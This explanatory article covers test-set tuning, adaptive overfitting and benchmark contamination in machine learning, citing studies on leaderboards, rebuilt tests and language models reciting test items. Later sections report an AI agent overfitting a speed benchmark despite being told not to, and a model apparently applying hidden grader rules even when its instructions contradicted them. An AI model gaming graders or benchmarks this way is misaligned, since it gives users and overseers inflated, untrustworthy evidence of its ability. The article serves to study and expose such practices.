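# Optimising an AI model on the scenarios it will be tested and used on: legitimate practice or benchmark overfitting

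## What does it mean to optimise a model on its test scenarios, and why was it forbidden?

Machine learning builds software from examples. A developer collects examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a program, called the model, until its outputs fit the examples. This adjustment is called training. The developer then runs the model on a test to measure how good it is. A public test that many developers use to compare their models is called a benchmark.

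Optimising a model on its test scenarios means letting knowledge of the test shape the model. Developers may know the test questions, the scores that earlier versions earned on them, or only what kind of task to expect and under what conditions. Textbooks have long forbidden developers to use the questions or the scores. It is less clear whether they may use knowledge of the task, but the companies that build language models (the text-producing models behind chatbots) now do so openly.

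### The three-way split

The usual precaution is to divide the data before building anything. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's online course for developers, describes the standard arrangement. The model learns from the training set. The developer then compares versions of the model on a separate validation set and adjusts the design, the input features, or the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each correction during training). The developer does not use the test set for any of these decisions, and reports the final model's score on it.

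The separate sets are necessary because a model can fit its training examples too well. Duda, Hart and Stork (2001), in *Pattern Classification*, illustrate this with a program that sorts salmon from sea bass by width and lightness. A boundary that winds around every fish in the training sample separates the two species perfectly, but it classifies a new fish that is most likely a salmon as a bass. A smoother boundary misclassifies some of the training fish but is more accurate on new ones. The winding boundary is overfitted, which means that it fits chance features of one sample as well as the pattern that will recur.

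A test score is useful because it estimates something nobody can observe directly, the model's error on cases still to come. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for a test case, $y_i$ for its correct answer and $\ell$ for the penalty for a wrong output. The error on a test of $n$ cases, and the error that the developer wants to know, are

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

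The left-hand quantity is the average over the test, and the right-hand quantity is the average over the whole distribution, meaning all the cases that could turn up, weighted by how often each occurs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together let a reader treat the test average as an estimate of the distribution average. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

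Google's course gives an example of test data that isn't independent of the training data. A spam filter reaches 99% precision on both sets, which looks suspiciously good. Many test emails turn out to be duplicates of training emails, because nobody removed the duplicates before splitting the database. The 99% therefore doesn't show how well the filter will work on new emails.

### The rule against tuning on the test

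A test can also lose its independence without anyone copying answers, though more slowly. Duda and Hart gave an early textbook warning about this in *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973), the first version of the fish-sorting book. The passage is quoted in *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. Duda and Hart wrote that early researchers often designed and tested a classifier on the same data. A less obvious problem, they added, arises when someone refines a classifier many times, guided each time by its result on the same test. They called this "training on the testing data" and remarked that it "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained". The best-known image for the rule comes from a later textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, also quoted in the chapter, which says to keep the test set in a vault and bring it out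 only at the end.

Researchers can easily break this rule in good faith. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* describes a researcher who has 1,000 items, trains on 900 and tests on 100. An existing method scores 68% and the researcher's own method scores 64%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, tries again, and after eight experiments reaches 77% and reports it. No test answer has entered the training data, but scores on 100 items vary by chance. A model that is right 64% of the time will score between about 59% and 69% on most batches of that size. Eight versions that were all 64% accurate and made errors independently would on average produce a best score of about 71%, which is higher than the existing method's score even though the researcher's method has not improved.

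Optimising a model on its test scenarios, or test-set tuning, means choosing settings, prompts or versions by their score on the test set, without training on its answers. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares this with validation-tuning. Both methods train a model with each setting from the same pool, and test-tuning differs only in keeping the model with the highest accuracy on the test set rather than the validation set. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation in scores that comes from making such choices repeatedly with feedback from the same test. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the problem starts as soon as a team changes its model in response to a score on the held-out data. The model and the data are then no longer independent, and the team can keep climbing a public ranking while its model gets no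 better on new cases.

Researchers often break the rule, even though many take it seriously. Fregonara and colleagues note that many regard a breach as a "cardinal sin" that might even count as scientific fraud, and then list well-known software that commits it. The official example code for PyTorch, a popular programming library, checks the model against the validation images of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) after every pass through the training data, and keeps the best version. Because the official test labels are often secret, researchers commonly report their final result on those same validation images. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that practitioners put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use, although statistics prescribed locking them away. Fregonara and colleagues found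 that breaking the rule does inflate scores, but often only slightly.

### Two jobs for a test

All of this reasoning assumes that the test cases stand in for others, as they often do. A driving examiner watches a learner on a few streets to judge how well they would drive elsewhere, since the licence covers every road in the country. A learner who has rehearsed the examiner's exact route all week may well pass, but the pass will be weaker evidence that they can drive on other roads.

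Suppose an engineer runs an acceptance check to see whether a lift stops level at all twelve floors of its building. If the lift stops too low at the seventh floor, the engineer adjusts the controller for that floor and runs the check again. This is tuning on the test, but no one would object, because the check covers every floor the lift will serve. However, twelve level stops with an empty car do not show that the lift will stop level tomorrow with eight people in it and a worn cable.

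Freiesleben and Zezulka separate several inferences that people draw from one score: to further cases from the same distribution (generalisation), to other benchmarks (extrapolation), and to a decision about what to do with the model. Each inference has its own conditions. A decision, for example, needs a rule for turning scores into action, and that rule must reflect the possible gains and losses. The vault protects the first inference but has no bearing on whether the test resembled the job.

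That gap can be wide. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that does well on a set of legal questions. The result fits the claim that the model is good at legal reasoning, but it fits equally well the claim that the model is good at answering questions about a text it is given, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three claims predict the same results on the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current authority. Adding more questions of the same kind may not show which claim is right. Reynolds concludes that a score supports a use only relative to a named target. The lift engineer has the advantage of a target that is short and that anyone can write down.

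For a language model in a product, the target is the deployment distribution, meaning the cases the model meets in use and how often each occurs. Deployment-targeted optimisation is training or tuning on those cases and conditions, or on close copies of them. Cases that differ in kind from those the developer trained or tuned on are out-of-distribution. Transfer is how much of a gain on the trained cases also appears on others. The driving examiner needs much more transfer than the lift engineer, who needs hardly any.

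Most AI products fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers of agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) to start with 20 to 50 test tasks taken from real failures. The bug tracker and the customer-support queue are good places to find them. At first, the tasks measure what the agent can do, and developers work to raise a low score. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the same tasks can then serve as a regression suite, which developers rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken.

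Suppose a company tunes its support agent until it handles all 50 old complaints correctly. The result is excellent as an acceptance check, because 50 known faults are gone. It is a poor forecast of how the agent will handle next month's complaints, because the 50 were only a sample of what customers send in and the agent has been tuned to get those particular ones right. The company needs fresh complaints for the forecast, since even relevant test cases drawn from real use can't be reused for this purpose after tuning.

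*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives a formal test of whether a score is enough to act on. It treats the evidence a benchmark returns and the right deployment decision as two functions of the system being tested. If two systems produce identical evidence but require different decisions, the evidence cannot support the decision. For example, two support agents might both score 90%, while one fails by giving clumsy answers and the other by paying refunds to strangers.

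The dispute over targeted training depends on what the test is for. When a developer trains a model for the tasks, formats and working conditions it will meet, does the model become better for its users, or does only its score improve? And what can people still infer from the score?

### From test answers to live use

"Training for the test" covers practices with very different consequences. The table lists them in order, from those closest to the test itself to those closest to actual use.

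| Practice | What it does to the meaning of the score |
|---|---|
| Training on the test's own answers | The score may reflect recall of those items and is no longer evidence about new ones. |
| Tuning settings on test scores | The score tends to run too high, by more when there are many tries and few test cases. |
| Training on examples similar to the test's | The score holds for near neighbours of the test items and may overstate ability further away. |
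| Training on the task's format | The score mixes ability with preparation, so comparison with less prepared models becomes unfair. |
| Training on records of live use | A score on later, unused records is a fair forecast for similar users and weak evidence about others. |
| Adapting the model to each case as it arrives | The score belongs to the model plus its adaptation procedure, and holds only where that procedure also runs in use. |

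Contamination means that the training data contains a benchmark's own questions, answers or hidden grading rules. It can be accidental, since language models train on huge collections of web pages and the benchmarks are on the web too. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating by AI agents that build models, distinguishes three routes for test information to reach a model. Records from one source, such as the same patient or device, can end up in both the training and test sets. The training set can contain near-duplicates of test cases. Or the developer can tune the model to the test set by querying the scoring program repeatedly.

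It is hard to separate near-duplicates of test questions from examples that are merely similar. The usual filters look for matching strings of words, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that these miss a question with the same content in other words. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues) studies machine-written training data that is close to a benchmark but contains none of it, and calls this benchmaxxing. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) uses the word for training towards benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. Heiner's definition is more useful, because practice material that resembles a test may also resemble the work, in which case training on it helps users.

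A developer can also train a model on the kind of task a test uses without copying anything else from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and say it is not malpractice. Their examples include mixing question-and-answer templates into a model's early training, and choosing training data by how well trial models trained on it do on benchmarks. They object to comparing models that have had different amounts of this training, because one may beat another only through more practice at multiple-choice questions. They propose train-before-test, which means giving every model under comparison the same task-specific training before scoring them.

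Developers train agents by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic graders. They can model an environment on a benchmark, a customer's office software, or both. An agent also depends on its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let a language model act. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Tuning the harness on test scores is therefore also test-set tuning, even if the model never changes.

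Records of live use provide the training cases closest to a model's actual work, but they always lag behind current use. Adapting the model as it is used avoids that delay. For example, a translation system might adjust to a document's vocabulary before translating it. Doing the same during a test is legitimate as long as the reference translation stays hidden from the system. But if the vendor turns adaptation off in the product to save computing time, customers get a different system from the one that was tested.

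## How much does tuning on the test set inflate a score?

Tuning small models on the test set over a few dozen tries adds between 0.1 and 3 percentage points to their scores. This is less than a simple calculation of the gain from luck predicts, and far less than someone could gain by deliberately exploiting the test.

### The luck of the best version

Suppose a developer trains thirty versions of a model, each of which would classify exactly 80% of future cases correctly. On a test of $n$ examples, the standard error of a version with true accuracy $p$, which is the typical distance between its score and that accuracy, is

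$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}}\approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 points when the test has 1,000 examples. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of thirty scores lies on average 2.04 standard errors above the true value. The developer who reports the best version will therefore report about 82.6%, although no version is better than 80%.

For $k$ versions the bonus grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, so trying more versions adds little to it. With 1,000 versions instead of thirty, the best would score about 84%. Adding test examples shrinks the bonus much more, by reducing $\sigma$. With 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, the bonus for thirty versions drops from 2.6 points to 0.8.

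Inflation is usually smaller in practice, partly because versions of one model tend to fail on the same examples. A test that happens to be easy raises all thirty scores without giving any of them an advantage. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half, to 1.3 points.

The versions also differ in true quality. Suppose their true accuracies spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of thirty would then score nearly 87% on average, with about 5.6 of the extra points coming from higher true accuracy and only one from luck. A badly chosen setting can lower a model's score far more than chance does, so ordinary tuning mostly finds settings that would also have scored best on any similar test.

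### When each score guides the next try

A developer who uses each test score to build the next model can inflate the score much more than one who only picks the highest of thirty. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every record by coin flip, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 held out. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then classified records by a vote of the 500 strongest.

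The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out records and 50% on fresh ones, a difference of 13 points, or 26 standard errors. Only picking the best of 10,000 random classifiers would have added about two points by luck. The rest came from combining hundreds of small chance effects that all raised the score on these particular records.

The mathematical study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how many questions an analyst can safely ask of one sample of $n$ records when each question may depend on earlier answers. Each question is a request for an average, such as one model's accuracy. If the analyst fixes all $m$ questions in advance, a sample of order $\log m/\tau^2$ is enough to keep every answer within $\tau$ of the truth. If the analyst adapts and sees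 exact averages, the sample must grow in proportion to $m$, because the analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole sample from a number of exact answers proportional to $n$, then ask one more question whose answer is badly wrong about the wider population.

Dwork and colleagues proposed using differential privacy, which adds noise to answers so that none depends much on any one record. An analyst who can learn little about individual records cannot fit a model to their peculiarities. With suitable noise, a sample of $n$ records can support a number of adaptive questions that is nearly exponential in $n$, but the computation is impractically slow. A fast version adds independent noise to each answer and can handle about $n^2$ questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can preserve even mild validity beyond about $n^2$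 questions.

Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into a tool called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's queries about the held-out data. For each model, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they disagree, it returns the held-out figure with noise added. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth, even for exponentially many queries, provided that fewer than roughly $n^2$ of them are overfitted. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout reported an accuracy within about four points of the true 50%.

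### The Ladder

A public competition doesn't need an accurate score for every entry, only for each team's best. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used this to design a simpler defence. They first showed how easily an entrant could cheat on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants upload predicted labels for a test set and see a score, which Kaggle rounded only at the fifth decimal place. A cheat can upload random guesses, keep those that get more than half the labels right, and take a majority vote on every item. After $k$ uploads, the inflation is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items. Choosing the best of $k$ entries gives inflation of about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which grows far more slowly with $k$.

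Under the Ladder, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again. Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, an entrant can clear a margin of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so the leaderboard gives away very little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt proved that, whatever strategy the entrant uses, the published best score is with high probability within an error of order

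$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The Ladder avoids the $n^2$ limit by giving no estimate for entries that fail to improve. It also assumes that entrants do not open extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

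Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest. They suggested this was because a researcher who uses the test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule by hand. This explanation may apply well beyond Kaggle.

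### Rebuilt tests and old competitions

By 2019, researchers had been competing for about a decade on two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten classes). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both to check how much this had inflated scores. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original selection instructions. Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

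It would be natural to blame years of tuning on the old test, but there are other candidates. Write $L_S$ for a model's error on the old test and $L_D$ for its error on the population from which the old test came, with $S'$ and $D'$ for the new test and its population. Then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is a difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling luck. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one point at most. To tell the other two apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more rounds of feedback from the old test, so overfitting should have made their scores drop more on the new test, but they dropped less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking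 of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues also made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images. The versions differed only in how large a share of paid labellers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points lower than on the original test to 2.1 points higher. A small change in how people select images can therefore explain the whole drop. However, the study could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the ranking or the trend.

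Kaggle's records are free of the problem of mismatched populations because the company usually splits each test set at random. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest and on the private part only after it ends. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of it. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, average public and private scores differed by no more than two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one, as would be expected by chance. Public and private scores matched closely even in a contest with over 35,000 submissions.

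The best entries are the most likely to have overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top tenth separately. In the most popular contests, the public and private scores of these entries differed by about one point at most. Five contests showed larger average differences. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random, and the other four had very little independent test data. For instance, one public test contained 90 examples, and another contest drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, which agrees with the calculation above that chance has little effect on scores at that size.

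### A direct measurement

These studies inferred overfitting from public records, years after the tuning. In October 2026 Fregonara and colleagues measured it by tuning the same models in both ways. They used CIFAR-10, a small synthetic digit task called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On each benchmark they tested eight model designs, the largest with 142 million parameters, far smaller than a current language model.

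Each design went through thirty runs. In every run the researchers drew a new random split of the data, picked thirty random configurations of settings such as the learning rate, and trained a model with each. That makes 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all. They then chose one configuration by validation accuracy, $\lambda^*_{\text{val}}$, and one by test accuracy, $\lambda^*_{\text{test}}$. With $A(\lambda, D_{\text{test}})$ for the test accuracy of configuration $\lambda$, the overfitting gap is

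$$\Delta_{\text{AO}}=A(\lambda^*_{\text{test}},D_{\text{test}})-A(\lambda^*_{\text{val}},D_{\text{test}}).$$

The average gap is a fair estimate of the inflation. The validation-tuned model was chosen without using the test set, so its test score isn't inflated by lucky selection. Since the validation and test sets are the same size, tuning on either finds equally good models on average.

The table compares the measured gap with the bonus that the earlier formula predicts for thirty equally good versions with independent errors. All figures are averages over the eight designs, and the middle three columns are in percentage points.

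| Benchmark | Test examples (approx.) | Predicted bonus | Measured gap | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 41% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
| RTE | 509 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 26% |

The measured gap was between a quarter and a half of the prediction. Often there was no gap, nearly always because selecting on the validation set and selecting on the test set led to the same configuration. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the test for one MNIST-1D design with 100 configurations and larger data sets, and 53% of runs still showed no gap. They connect this with a 2019 finding by Mania and colleagues that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so choosing among them on the test set can do little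 to inflate the score.

Test-tuning had a statistically significant advantage after only about three configurations on four of the benchmarks, and after about thirteen on CIFAR-10. Even a small advantage can reach significance this quickly, because both methods choose from the same thirty models and test-tuning always wins or ties. The study counts a tie as half a win, so the win rate starts at 50% and rises as soon as the two methods pick different models in a few runs.

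In 35 of the 40 pairings of a design with a benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so a new random split and new starting values would typically change the score by more than test-tuning did. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because test-tuning only raises scores, while random variation averages out over many runs.

When every design was tuned on the test set, the rankings were almost the same as with tuning on the validation set. The top design was the same on every benchmark, and the full ranking was identical on three. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring designs swapped places, but in both cases the difference between the two was within run-to-run noise.

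### Should researchers tune on the test openly?

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the field should accept test-set tuning as normal practice and that researchers should report it openly. The recommendation to report it is easy to accept, since many researchers already tune this way and readers are better off knowing about it.

The first half depends on all developers tuning the same way. On MRPC, BERT-base ranks seventh of eight when all the models are tuned on the validation set. If its developers alone tuned on the test set, its average score would rise from 82.3% to 83.8%, moving it to fifth. RoBERTa-base would move from second to first if only its developers did this. Leaderboards rarely enforce equal tuning, and a rule that allows tuning on the test set rewards the developers who do it most.

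Tuning on the test set also doesn't produce a better model. Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the test-tuned models had lost the advantage they showed on the original test. When a validation set is available, tuning on the test set instead produces an equally good model but a less accurate estimate of its performance.

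The reassuring numbers also come from a weak form of tuning. The researchers drew all thirty configurations at random, so their search lacked the feedback that theory identifies as dangerous, where each score influences the next try. They acknowledge this, and add that their gaps come from a single search, whereas inflation on a public benchmark can build up across many research groups. To see how far overfitting could go, they trained the models directly on the test data. Accuracy reached 100% on both image benchmarks (they count MNIST-1D as one) and between 98.9% and 100% on the language tasks. Choosing among thirty random configurations had produced less than a tenth of the possible inflation.

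An AI agent can use far more of that room to overfit than a random search can. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu had an agent work for a month on a program that searches text for patterns, aiming for speed on a large public benchmark. Luu told the agent not to overfit but barely supervised it. The program ended up 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on the benchmark. On a different set of searches it was ten times slower, and some searches took too long to finish. The agent could rewrite the whole program after every result, which gave it many more ways to fit the benchmark than choosing a learning rate would. This is a single case about speed rather than accuracy, but agents now do a good deal of development work in this kind of loop.

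### Why reused benchmarks still drove progress

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, the co-inventor of the Ladder, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers broke the statistical rules for decades, and the field advanced anyway. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that this was possible because a benchmark's value lies in how it ranks models, and rankings hold up much better than scores when the benchmark is reused.

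Model rankings also tend to carry over to tests that are not rebuilt copies of the original. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and a model that does better on ImageNet tends to do better on other image collections. Researchers built ImageNot to match ImageNet in size but filled it with noisy pictures from the web and made it as different as they could in other ways. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar data sets.

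A ranking was enough for progress, because a researcher choosing which of two designs to build on only needs to know which is better. If tuning adds about a point to both scores, the choice stays the same. A benchmark could therefore measure accuracy poorly and still be a good guide to what to try next. A ranking is not enough for someone who needs the actual accuracy, such as a hospital deciding whether a classifier makes few enough mistakes to use.

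Hardt writes that researchers "got away with it mostly by sheer luck", and he doesn't expect that luck to hold for language models. The designs in the ImageNet comparisons all learned from the same training set, so a higher rank reflected a better design. Developers of language models each assemble their own training data, largely from the web, so a higher rank may reflect only more training for the test task. Benchmarks now often combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and on some popular ones, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

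## How does training towards a test differ from having seen the test?

A model that has seen a test can score well by recalling the answers, whereas a model trained towards the test has practised similar questions but still has to work out each answer. Seeing the test and training towards it can raise a score by the same amount, so telling them apart takes evidence about the training data or about what the model can recite.

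### What goes in and what comes out

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, sort the possibilities by what enters training and what evidence it leaves. They call contamination "benchleaking". They call it "benchmaxxing" when developers optimise for a benchmark without training on the test examples, such as by writing similar practice questions, tuning to the answer format or guessing what a grader rewards. Their definition of benchmaxxing is broader than Heiner's because it includes some practice that may also help users. "Targeted training" is a more neutral name for it.

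| | Ordinary benchmarking | Targeted training ("benchmaxxing") | Contamination ("benchleaking") |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters training | No test examples and nothing aimed at the test | Data like the test's, but no test examples | Test questions, reference answers or hidden grading tests |
| What the model can then do | Solve new cases about as well as the score suggests | Solve cases like the test's better than other cases | Recall particular test items |
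| Typical evidence | Scores hold on fresh or altered versions of the test | High scores fall on fresh or altered versions | The model reproduces test items that were not in its input |

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), Hasan, Babar and colleagues describe a nearly pure case of contamination. They trained small language models, none with more than 220 million parameters, on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a benchmark whose ten parts include law, medicine, mathematics and translation. In one experiment, they trained each model on nine parts and tested it on all ten. A model with 69 million parameters beat the best leaderboard score of May 2025 on all nine parts it had trained on. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it scored 88.5%, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

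On OpenBookQA, the science quiz left out of its training, the same model scored zero, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.2%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the small model apparently had not even learned to answer in the required form. Hasan and colleagues deliberately cheated as much as they could, so the experiment shows what is possible on an open benchmark, not what leading developers do. A large model that had memorised a test would also be harder to catch this way, because it could still answer many new questions correctly.

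### Reciting the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model writing out test items that were not in its prompt. Qin and colleagues looked for this in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by one test question, and the software cuts off whatever the model writes after its answer. Qin and colleagues instead let each model write until it reached the output limit, then searched the extra text for other items from the same test set.

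The model's output counted as a match only if it reproduced the whole question, its options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. The rule allowed differences in capitals and spacing, but not paraphrases. For programming problems, only the benchmark's own reference code counted, even if a different program worked.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base met this standard often. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a Python programming benchmark, it wrote out the next four in test order with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble", which programming skill would not explain. The table shows the share of each test set that the four models reproduced, for seven of the 20 benchmarks.

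| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
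| WinoGrande (sentence completion) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande row is a false positive. The benchmark uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it. This explains why all four models have nearly the same rate.

A model may have seen an item and still not recite it when prompted this way, so a rate of zero does not show that the training data was clean. The strict rule can also miss obvious exposure. ERNIE can recite nearly all of HumanEval, so it has plainly seen the problems. Yet its rate was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more tests and its own reference code.

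To measure how much of each score came from reproduced items, Qin and colleagues marked all of those items wrong and kept the number of questions the same. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell from 80.0 to 75.0, Hy3's fell by 1.3 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5.

This rescoring is harsh because it also removes points for questions the model could have solved unaided. It cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the same figures allow a milder estimate. ERNIE recited 80.1% of the test questions, and these account for the 74 lost points, so it had answered about 92% of them correctly. The other 19.9% account for the remaining 17.2 points, so it answered about 86% of those correctly. If those questions were new to the model, seeing the rest of the test had raised its score by about five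 points.

The items ERNIE did not recite may not have been new to it, however. It recited the others in test order, which suggests that its training data included whole test files. In that case the 86% is inflated as well. The recitations show that ERNIE saw the tests, but a buyer can't work out from them how good it would be if it had not.

### Knowing what the grader checks

Many agent benchmarks have no answer to recite, so an agent that has seen the test leaves different evidence. In Terminal-Bench, an agent follows written instructions at a computer's command line, and hidden tests then check the result. If the agent states a requirement that appears only in those tests, it may have learned that requirement in training.

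Qin and colleagues looked for such statements in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, repeating a study by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026). One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. The researchers asked the model to list its instructions, and wrote the opening words of its reasoning themselves so that it would continue by listing what it had been told. Its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

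When asked for a list, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on six. When the researchers ran 63 tasks without asking for a list, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule on nine and K3 on one. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in later training, when Moonshot gave the new one much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro therefore probably learned the rules at that stage.

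Some of these cases could be good guesses. An automatic judge counted them, and vocal ranges for chorales are in any harmony textbook. Guessing is less likely to explain the whole difference between K3.1 Pro and K3, because the two models share a base and should guess about equally well. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule. A model that had only guessed at a sensible convention should have dropped it when told otherwise.

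A model can learn a hidden rule without reading it in any text. If a developer used the benchmark's own tests as the grader in reinforcement learning, the model would earn rewards for obeying the rules and could learn them by trial and error. Nobody has shown that Moonshot did this. The probes also count the tasks on which a rule came up, not the points gained from knowing it, so they don't show how much the company's reported score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 depends on such knowledge.

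Kimi K3 itself has a habit that suggests targeted training instead. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs on biology tasks in which much of the model's reasoning was about how to satisfy a "grader", even when there was none. A model can pick up this habit from any large collection of automatically marked tasks, but it needs a lucky guess or contact with a particular test to identify the four vocal ranges that test's grader checks.

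### Low loss and fresh questions

Researchers can also look for signs of exposure without getting a model to recite anything. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). For a text of $T$ tokens, its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

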